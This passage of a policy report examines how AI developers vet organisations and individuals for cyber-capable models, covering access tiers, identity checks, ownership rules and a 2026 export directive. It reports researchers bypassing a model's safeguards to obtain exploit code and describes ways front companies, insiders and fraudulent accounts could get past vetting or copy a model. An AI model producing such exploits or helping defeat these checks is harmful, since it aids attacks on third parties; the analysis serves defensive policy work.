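| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

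An owner or administrator of the organisation's account submits a single application with the organisation's legal name, address and business registration number, identity details, and a description of the team's security work. For Defense Access, the organisation also attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys, the codes that let software call the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it must use phishing-resistant authentication and stop using long-lived keys.

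At this level, Anthropic does not ask for evidence of past security work. If a real company lied about its purpose, Anthropic could therefore find little in the application that was false.

Red Team Access requires more. An established testing firm must provide one proof in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a redacted contract, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months. A company with its own red team must show that it runs a serious security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand.

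Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Checking at the source makes forged documents less useful.

A company registered last week could not meet these requirements, but a patient attacker might, by setting up a small firm and doing real testing work for a year. A CVE credit is weaker evidence of good intentions than it may seem, because it shows that the firm can find software flaws, which a skilled criminal can also do. Long-established firms have more to lose from a ban, which may deter them from misusing a model, though it proves nothing about their intentions.

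An applicant for Specialized Access must show that it has permission to test critical systems and must list what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power station does not by itself qualify a company. Anthropic reviews every application at this level together with the US government.

Some grounds for refusal have little to do with the applicant's honesty. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether local law could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and whether someone could divert the capabilities elsewhere. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. If an honest security firm were refused on any of these grounds, it would count as a false positive in measurements of the checks, although Anthropic might consider the refusal correct.

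An applicant who fails can try again after seven days. This helps honest organisations that sent the wrong document, but it also gives dishonest ones another chance. If a check catches a misuser with probability *s* on each independent attempt, the chance of getting through at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − *s*^*k*.

With a detection rate of 90%, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 41% of the time. This calculation applies better to someone who applies through five companies with no visible connection than to one company that applies five times, because a reviewer can compare applications from the same company.

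### OpenAI's enterprise route

OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity is called Daybreak. The Stack reported the launch of the programme's two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised offensive work. Individuals can apply only for Blue, through a separate process.

Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company fills in an intake form, and Persona, an identity-verification firm, asks the company's contact person by email to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate equivalent of "Know Your Customer". OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself and decides which tier, if any, to approve. In a more recent description, OpenAI directs companies to apply inside its products, where an administrator must approve and submit the application. Governments apply separately.

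OpenAI says it evaluates identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor resembles Anthropic's test for Glasswing because both consider the benefits of admitting someone. A large contract does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI states in *Request Daybreak Access*, the form for prospective members, that its requests for identification and professional details are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It expects them to reduce the risk meaningfully in combination with its other safeguards. This claim is reasonable but hard to test, since OpenAI does not say on the form how many misusers it expects to stop.

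An organisation's level of approval determines which models it can use and which safeguards are relaxed. Blue approval, for example, reduces refusals from GPT-6 Sol but leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra in place. Red approval relaxes the safeguards on both and makes the organisation eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for security work. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and by default an organisation's software can reach it only from approved internet addresses. These separate approvals let OpenAI reconsider a customer before giving it access to more dangerous capabilities.

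OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, the terms attached to an August 2026 copy of the form, also imposes legal duties on the organisation. The organisation must warrant that its answers are true, report any material change, and take responsibility for everything that happens under its approved credentials. If a breach of the terms leads to a third-party claim, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on its liability. Government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to cover these costs are exempt from doing so.

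These terms give a large company a strong financial reason to supervise its staff. They would have much less effect on a front company, which may have no assets to recover and whose owners may plan to abandon it anyway.

### After approval

After OpenAI or Anthropic approves a large organisation, the organisation's own administrators choose who gets the relaxed safeguards. OpenAI requires them to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. Anthropic's business customers do much the same, except on its Team plan, where Defense Access automatically covers every user. For Anthropic's two higher tiers, administrators may add only people on the team named in the application, but they don't need to ask Anthropic each time.

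Approval normally covers only an organisation's internal work. Without this limit, an approved company could sell access to people the developer had never checked, much as a cloud customer could rent out its chips to others. Anthropic makes an exception for managed services, in which the approved firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but it does not yet approve products that let outsiders write prompts. OpenAI bars its members from passing Daybreak on to customers and refers firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme.

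Some restrictions remain for everyone. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Approval for cybersecurity does not relax its safeguards on biology. OpenAI also keeps some safeguards for Red members.

Anthropic requires members to let it retain data to look for misuse, and by default its staff may review requests that automated systems have flagged. An exception applies to organisations already exempt from data retention on its most advanced models. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI customers who want zero data retention must arrange it separately from Daybreak approval.

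Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want exemptions from record storage, because their prompts may contain confidential information. But these exemptions leave the developer with less to examine after an incident, and make it harder to notice misuse that becomes clear only over many requests. A customer with both relaxed safeguards and no stored records therefore needs a more careful check at the start.

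Both companies reserve the right to end access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and may remove a customer for serving outside customers without approval. OpenAI may suspend a customer without a refund if it thinks this is necessary for the security of its services. A customer that loses access still knows about any software flaws it has found and keeps any exploits it has written.

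### Excluding companies by ownership

Anthropic applies an ownership test to all its customers, whether or not they want restricted capabilities. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) barred organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from places where the company does not offer its products, such as China, regardless of where the organisations themselves operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places.

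The company argued that authoritarian governments can legally force firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also worried that these firms would use Claude to develop competing models. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected, and that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were helping to evade controls on American technology.

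An ownership test catches foreign subsidiaries that openly declare their parent company. If a Chinese company registers a business in Singapore and lists itself as the sole shareholder, a check of the registered address would find nothing wrong, but the shareholder register would show the Chinese owner.

The rule is less clear when ownership passes through several companies. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singaporean holding company, which owns 60% of a start-up in Dublin. Multiplying the shares gives the Beijing company an indirect stake of 36%, below the threshold. If one instead traces control through each company, the Beijing company controls the holding company, which controls the start-up. Anthropic does not specify in its announcement which method it uses, though its broader wording about control would probably cover this case.

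That broader wording matters because someone with a small stake can control a company. A founder may hold shares with extra votes, or a minority investor may have the right to appoint most of the directors. A 50% rule misses both arrangements, and owners can also evade it by holding shares through nominees.

It is unclear how Anthropic checks ownership. The announcement gives the rule but no procedure, and the Cyber Verification Program does not tell organisations to prepare a list of owners. However, a reviewer can use a registration number to look up shareholders in countries with open registers.

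The test also doesn't catch people who hide their link to the company. Anthropic later alleged that operators linked to Alibaba, one of the firms the *Financial Times* had expected the rule to affect, used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. If the allegation is right, the rule kept out subsidiaries that were open about Alibaba's ownership but did not stop these operators. Yet it excludes a European manufacturer with a Chinese majority shareholder, even if its staff only want help with spreadsheets.

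### The government's part in choosing partners

AI developers gain considerable influence over the security industry by deciding which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models affects which security companies have an advantage. Anthropic suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work. In the United States, the federal government has taken on part of the role instead.

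President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as an order to protect federal systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), developers may give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access. Developers may also work with the government to choose those partners.

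Developers can decline to do either. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, quotes a clause stating that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. But the government can apply pressure in other ways. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration in the same month, and a separate export-control directive suspended access to two Anthropic models. Developers have reason to consider both episodes when deciding whether to cooperate.

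Under the order, early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company, a bank and a security vendor could all claim to serve these aims, and the order offers no obvious way to choose between them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises companies that want to become trusted partners to engage carefully with the government.

The administration finalised a framework in August 2026 that may contain more detailed rules, but according to a CBS News headline it "remains hidden", and reports in September described confusion about the arrangements. If the criteria are secret, organisations cannot prepare good applications, and outsiders cannot judge whether the government applies the criteria consistently. But secrecy also prevents front companies from designing their applications around the rules. Anthropic, by contrast, published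 its list of acceptable evidence, which helps both honest and dishonest applicants.

The government also takes part in Anthropic's Specialized Access reviews. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible in the United States and abroad, which suggests that officials influence who can join. Anthropic does not say who decides when it and the government disagree, or whether the reviews follow the framework under the executive order.

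### People inside or near an approved organisation

In April 2026, the month Project Glasswing began, the press reported unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment. If the reports are accurate, a stricter check on Glasswing applicants would not have kept the intruders out, because they used an existing route and did not have to apply. The reports concern the people and systems around an organisation with access, and provide little evidence about how well Anthropic chose its partners.

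The rules Anthropic introduced in October address part of this problem. A company that uses outside testers cannot add them to its own application for Red Team Access, because the testing firm should submit its own. Organisations in the two higher tiers must attest that they run background checks, use devices they control and restrict outgoing network connections. Specialized Access also requires a single managed login system and protection against malware.

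Anthropic can enforce some of these rules through software. In its developer console, a workspace stays inactive until it meets the tier's technical requirements, and if an organisation exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces lose access. Anthropic can't use software to confirm that an organisation carried out a proper background check, so it relies on the organisation's word.

Limiting the number of users reduces the risk in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Suppose each user has an independent probability *q* of misusing the model or losing control of a login during a year. Among *n* users, the chance of at least one such incident is

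1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is one in a thousand, a purely hypothetical figure, the chance is about 2.5% for 25 users, 7% for 75 and 63% for 1,000. The limits on the higher tiers could therefore make a large difference to the chance at any one organisation.

They do less for the programme as a whole. Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion. If each had 25 users, 5,000 people would have access, and on the same assumption the chance of at least one incident in a year would exceed 99%. Even if Anthropic had judged every organisation correctly, it would still need to monitor what their users did.

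## Verifying individual users

Individuals who apply for restricted access have no company registration or client references to check, so the supplier usually starts by verifying their identity. OpenAI and Anthropic both hire the identity-verification firm Persona to do this, then decide themselves whether to grant access.

### What each step establishes

"Identity verification" covers several separate checks, and each of them stops different people.

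| Step | What a pass establishes | Whom it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | A government issued this document | Someone using forged or invented details |
| Match to a live face | The applicant is the person in the document's photograph | Someone using another person's document |
| Sanctions screening | The name is not on the lists searched | A listed person, or a front company's listed director |
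| Binding the person to the account | Whoever logs in holds the registered key | A thief with a stolen password |
| Repeat check | The account still meets the conditions | Someone who took over the account after approval |

An insider at a genuine organisation can pass all five, and so can a dishonest applicant who uses their own name and has a clean record. A front company can often pass too by putting forward a real employee with a valid passport.

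Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires applicants to have their original passport, driving licence or national identity card in hand, undamaged and in date. Anthropic rejects scans, photographs of photographs and digital identity cards on a phone. These rules make it harder to use a stolen image of someone's passport, which criminals can copy repeatedly, but they do less against a thief or relative who has the original.

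In a face check, the applicant takes a selfie, and software compares it with the photograph on the document. Liveness detection tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a picture or recording. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* lists it as part of Anthropic's process. Anthropic says applicants "may" have to take a selfie, so some may pass on the document alone. Even a perfect match doesn't show who uses the account later, because the person who passed the check can hand the account to someone else.

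Sanctions screening is easier for users because they don't have to upload anything. According to marketing material from Persona, which sells this service, OpenAI thought that asking everyone for government identification at sign-up "seemed excessive", and screened names against sanctions lists instead. Screening without a document relies on the name the user gives, so a sanctioned person who enters a false name will pass. Honest users may also fail the check because they share a name with someone on the list. OpenAI and Persona adjusted the matching rules to reduce these false matches.

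### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security professionals, on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for cybersecurity at the time. Automated monitors checked for suspicious activity, and OpenAI expected them to hinder some legitimate work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" and may want either to fix the flaws or to exploit them. People who verified their identity would face fewer such obstacles, and researchers who needed still more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

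On 14 April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It added further tiers for people willing to provide more evidence that they were defenders. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

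OpenAI also defended identity checks as a fair way to distribute access. It said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wanted "clear, objective criteria", such as strong KYC and identity verification, and planned to automate the process over time. It did not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". An independent researcher can produce a passport as easily as an employee of a large bank can, whereas Anthropic's Project Glasswing chose organisations by the importance of their software. But a passport shows only who someone is, and the more a supplier automates decisions around such evidence, the less it learns about what the person plans to do.

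By May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software*, OpenAI counted "thousands of individual defenders" as members. That month OpenAI described three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was in limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of how the access levels differ. In one, a user asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw in a popular web framework. With ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 declined and offered defensive help, such as a tool to check for affected versions. With Trusted Access, it wrote the demonstration and a vulnerable practice server to run it on. In another, the user asked the model to exploit the flaw on a live server. GPT-5.5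 with Trusted Access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built an attack tool and tested it on the practice server.

The user's words were the same at each level, and neither request included evidence of permission to attack anything. The difference came from the account's approval and the choice of model. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only more permissive, so a misuser who gains approval mainly gets fewer refusals. OpenAI said its safeguards would still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems for members with Trusted Access, which limits what a wrongly approved person can do.

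OpenAI has since become more cautious about individuals. In April, individual members could ask for the higher tiers, including GPT-5.4-Cyber. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that the company introduced the Blue and Red tiers in August. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, though OpenAI says some may have Red access as an exception. Applicants must be at least 18. Those approved for Blue generally get the newest models with ordinary safeguards, so a false identity is less useful to an attacker than if one passport gave access to everything.

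### What a security key adds

Checking a passport at sign-up does not protect the account afterwards. An attacker who steals a verified researcher's password also gets the reduced safeguards granted to that researcher. OpenAI responded by making members use Advanced Account Security, a setting that requires stronger login methods.

OpenAI introduced the requirement in stages. From 1 June 2026, individual members with access to the most permissive models had to turn the setting on, but OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* says it also accepted passkeys stored in software. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reported that from 1 September individual members would need a passkey held on a physical device or would fall back to ordinary access. Yubico (2026), which makes such devices, announced that day that the requirement had begun. OpenAI's later guidance gives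 existing individual members until 1 October to comply.

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of mathematically linked numbers. When the member registers a security key, the device generates both numbers, keeps the private one and gives OpenAI the public one. At each login, OpenAI sends a new random challenge, the device signs it with the private number, and OpenAI checks the signature with the public one. The private number never leaves the device, so a member cannot reveal it by mistake. The device also ties each signature to the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot collect one and use it there.

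OpenAI requires a security key that has current certification under FIDO2, the industry standard for passkeys, and holds a private number that nobody can export. During registration, the key must also send signed information about its model for OpenAI to check. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. Phones and password managers often copy passkeys between a person's devices, which is convenient but gives an attacker more places to steal them from.

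These rules work well against stolen passwords but less well against the stolen session cookies described earlier, because the attacker takes over a session after the member has used the key. To stop that, the supplier also has to shorten sessions or detect when one moves to a different computer.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* separates proving who the applicant is from protecting that person's later logins. Neither control reveals what the person wants to do, so a criminal who applied under their own name can still log in with their own key. The key also doesn't identify the person holding it, so a member can lend it to a friend. A reseller would find it harder to distribute a login to hundreds of customers, but could still log in to one account and pass their requests through it.

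The key can also lock out honest members. A member who loses every key can use a saved recovery key, but must then wait 48 hours to complete the recovery. A member who also loses the recovery keys may never get the account back. OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass these rules, which prevents an attacker from getting in by deceiving them.

### Checking the same person again

OpenAI can withdraw a member's approval if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key on the account. The member must then fix the problem and verify their identity again, with no guarantee of success. The new check could catch someone who had taken over the account and changed these settings, provided that it compares the person with the identity document. A thief who left the settings alone would not trigger this check.

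OpenAI has also repeated checks after finding a technical problem in its own verification process. It removed Blue access from the affected individuals and invited them to reapply under its current requirements. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user reported losing access this way after having been approved for more than a month. When the user reapplied, they received a message that their identity "couldn't be verified" or that the account was ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier result or change the new one.

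This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a good reason for the second decision. But the message covered both the possibility that the software had misread the passport and the possibility that OpenAI considered the person ineligible, and a clearer photograph could help only with the first.

Anthropic gives people several attempts and says most failures come from fixable problems with the photograph or document. If those attempts fail, they can ask the company to review their case. Persona holds the images, but Anthropic's staff can view the records when they review an appeal. Human review costs more than automatic refusal, but it lets the supplier find users it wrongly refused.

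### Verifying an organisation through a person

A supplier may also check an individual's identity to decide whether to trust an organisation. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a check of government identity documents for developers who use its models through its API. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* dates the announcement to April of that year. A person presents a document, and the organisation's account becomes verified.

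This check is quick and gives OpenAI a named person to contact or ban, but an employee's passport doesn't show who owns the company, what it does or who else uses the account. A front company therefore needs only one real person willing to go through the check.

Passing the document check did not guarantee access either. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a developer reported that Persona verified their identity on 8 August 2025, but that OpenAI then denied them access without an explanation or a chance to try again. The developer argued that passing the check proved their identity was legitimate. It probably did, but OpenAI's decision about access covered more than identity. Without an explanation, the developer could not tell whether the refusal was a mistake or followed a policy.

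Anthropic introduced a more demanding version in 2026, in which a representative supplies the organisation's registration details as well as their own identity document. This ties a real person to a real company, though Anthropic's list of things to prepare does not include proof that the person has authority to act for the company.

### The accounts used to copy Claude

The campaigns to copy Claude that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 involved at least 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its passport and selfie checks began after these campaigns, so the figures show the scale of abuse such checks would have had to stop, but don't test whether the checks work.

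Operators most often exploited the access routes for education, security research and startups. These routes are hard to police because students and new companies rarely have much of a track record to check. The laboratories also bought access from proxy services, which spread their traffic across Anthropic's own platform and other companies' clouds. These services mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, which made it harder to notice.

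Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence through internet addresses, technical data attached to requests, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. Other companies had seen some of the same operators. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Data from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with that company's public product plans, and saw the operators redirect nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

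Most of this evidence concerns what the accounts did after Anthropic gave them access. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records with its announcement, so outsiders cannot easily check the attribution. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, since it used the same announcement to argue for chip export controls.

Anthropic tightened verification on the exploited routes and added measures that apply after users gain access. It built software to detect copying and groups of coordinated accounts, shared technical clues with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, and began work on making Claude's answers less useful for training a rival model. These measures did not end the problem. In September, Anthropic reported a much larger operation that it linked to Alibaba. It is impossible to say how much the measures helped without knowing how many attempts failed.

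A face check on every account would have made the February campaigns harder to sustain. If each account needed a different living person, the operators would have had to find someone new whenever Anthropic closed an account, and Anthropic could have banned the person along with the account. This only works if the supplier can detect when the same person verifies more than one account.

The operators could also have used fewer accounts more heavily. At the later operation's rate of about 43,000 exchanges per account, 16 million exchanges would need about 370 accounts. A well-funded laboratory could probably recruit that many people. Identity checks would therefore work better with a usage limit for each person, or with close monitoring of the heaviest users.

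### Screening people for intent

In May OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence in who is using a model, what systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. A passport and a selfie help establish who the user is. To learn about the targets and the authorisation, a supplier has to ask the applicant, look for indirect signs or monitor later use. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI also considers "trust signals" such as the condition of the applicant's device. A well-maintained device may suggest that an account is secure, but professional criminals can also maintain their devices well.

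The polygraph is the best-studied attempt to find hidden intentions in a large workforce. In 2003, the National Research Council compared two thresholds for failing the test, using an example of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom were spies.

| Aim of the threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
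| Spare most innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the first threshold, investigators would have to find eight spies among the 1,606 people who failed. With the second, they would have only 41 people to investigate, but eight spies would keep their jobs. The second threshold classifies over 99.5% of people correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be correct for 99.9% because spies are so rare, which is the base-rate problem described in the first section.

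The example assumes that the polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the National Research Council thought the research justified. At that level, a randomly chosen spy would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent employee 90% of the time. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the Council's committee, added that the example also assumes that none of the spies tries to beat the test.

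The evidence behind any such figure was also poor. The Council estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of specific incidents, typically mock crimes. It is easier to test whether someone stole a particular envelope than whether they have ever betrayed a secret. An examiner screening job applicants has the harder task of predicting future behaviour from past behaviour. An AI supplier faces much the same problem when it asks a new applicant about intended use.

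The polygraph's error rates don't carry over to AI suppliers, whose questionnaires and trust signals could be more accurate than the polygraph or less. But the Council's warning about overconfidence seems relevant. It feared that agencies which trusted the polygraph too much would relax their other security measures. In a trusted access programme, the supplier deliberately relaxes other measures once an applicant passes, so a misuser who passes faces fewer safeguards than an ordinary customer.

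The Council recommended that, if agencies used the polygraph for screening at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation. It compared this with medicine, where doctors often follow an imprecise screening test with a more accurate one, and noted that the polygraph had no such follow-up. It saw good theoretical reasons to combine different tests but found no serious studies of such combinations.

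Suppose the 1,606 people who failed at the first threshold took a second test with the same error rates, and that its errors were independent of the first test's. It would flag about six of the eight spies and 256 of the 1,598 innocent people. The number of wrongly suspected people would fall by more than four-fifths, but there would still be about 40 of them for every spy flagged.

Unlike the polygraph examiners, an AI supplier can follow up by monitoring how an approved person uses the model. It could start someone it has doubts about on a lower tier, then review their record before allowing more access. This would work best against misuse that takes many requests, like the copying of Claude. It would help less against someone who behaves well until they have the access they want, or who needs only one answer.

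False suspicion may also affect some people more than others. The Council cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can show the physical reactions that polygraph examiners expect from liars.

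## Screening users by nationality

A supplier can also screen users by citizenship. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone.

### Exports that never leave the country

American export law covers technical knowledge as well as goods. The Export Administration Regulations apply to items with both civilian and military uses. Under these rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. For example, a Californian chip company that shows controlled drawings to an Indian engineer on a work visa needs a licence if sending the drawings to India would require one.

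According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the deemed export rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with certain protected statuses, such as refugees. For everyone else, BIS normally goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so someone born in Iran who became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The separate US rules on weapons are stricter. Under those rules, every citizenship a person has held counts, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. The civilian rule also applies to technology abroad. Under the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, releasing such technology to a Chinese employee in Germany is generally a "deemed reexport" to China.

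Restricting foreign companies is different from screening users by nationality. Mondaq's *Guide to Foreign Person Deemed Export Licenses* quotes the export regulations' definition of a foreign person, which includes companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. A Chinese firm's Delaware subsidiary is therefore not a foreign person, but Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule bars it. A Chinese citizen working at an American hospital on a visa is a foreign person, but the ownership rule doesn't affect her because her employer is American.

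The ownership rule also takes less work to apply than a nationality rule, because Anthropic has to establish who owns each customer rather than the nationality of every customer's employees. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the ownership rule might cost Anthropic "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

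### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials and shared a report on how its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

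Accounts of what followed differ. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the version of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow technique.

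The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instruction that Anthropic obtain a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person", "wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. That night Anthropic disabled both models for all customers but left its other models running.

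Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not present the evidence. The official who spoke to Axios gave a more general reason, that the model had to stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

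The second reason is a poor fit for a nationality rule, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass and the order left Americans free to use the model. Commerce probably chose nationality more because of its legal powers than because of any finding about who was dangerous. Export rules give it power over transfers to foreigners but little power over what Americans use at home. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) similarly argues that, without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have had nothing to use except private, one-off orders.

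### How access came back

Over the weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the order, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. On 18 June, four members of Congress added to the pressure in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), asking whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access.

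On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff (quoted in Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). He kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

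Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that Lutnick's letter ending the controls recorded Anthropic's pledge to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

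None of Anthropic's published commitments involves checking nationality. The company responded to the bypass by changing the model's behaviour for every user. It also maintains that the danger was small, because every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran this test itself, though it was working with Amazon and the government on the evidence at the time.

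### Whether using a model is an export

The order's legal basis was uncertain from the start, because people who use Fable 5 receive its answers while the model's weights stay on the supplier's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the cloud industry has relied on to treat remote use of software as not being an export. The pending Remote Access Security Act would also make little sense if Commerce could already control remote use.

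Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on whether access counts as a "release" of technology, which a deemed export requires. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The government could reply that access eventually gives away the technology through distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make an answer from Claude a release.

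Rozenshtein thinks the government had a narrower but plausible argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. That argument would support controls on dangerous answers, but to justify barring foreigners from the whole model, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

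The order's breadth was also new. Commerce has regularly sent companies private letters requiring licences, but Just Security notes that the letters on chip exports concerned specific buyers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### Why account data could not show who was foreign

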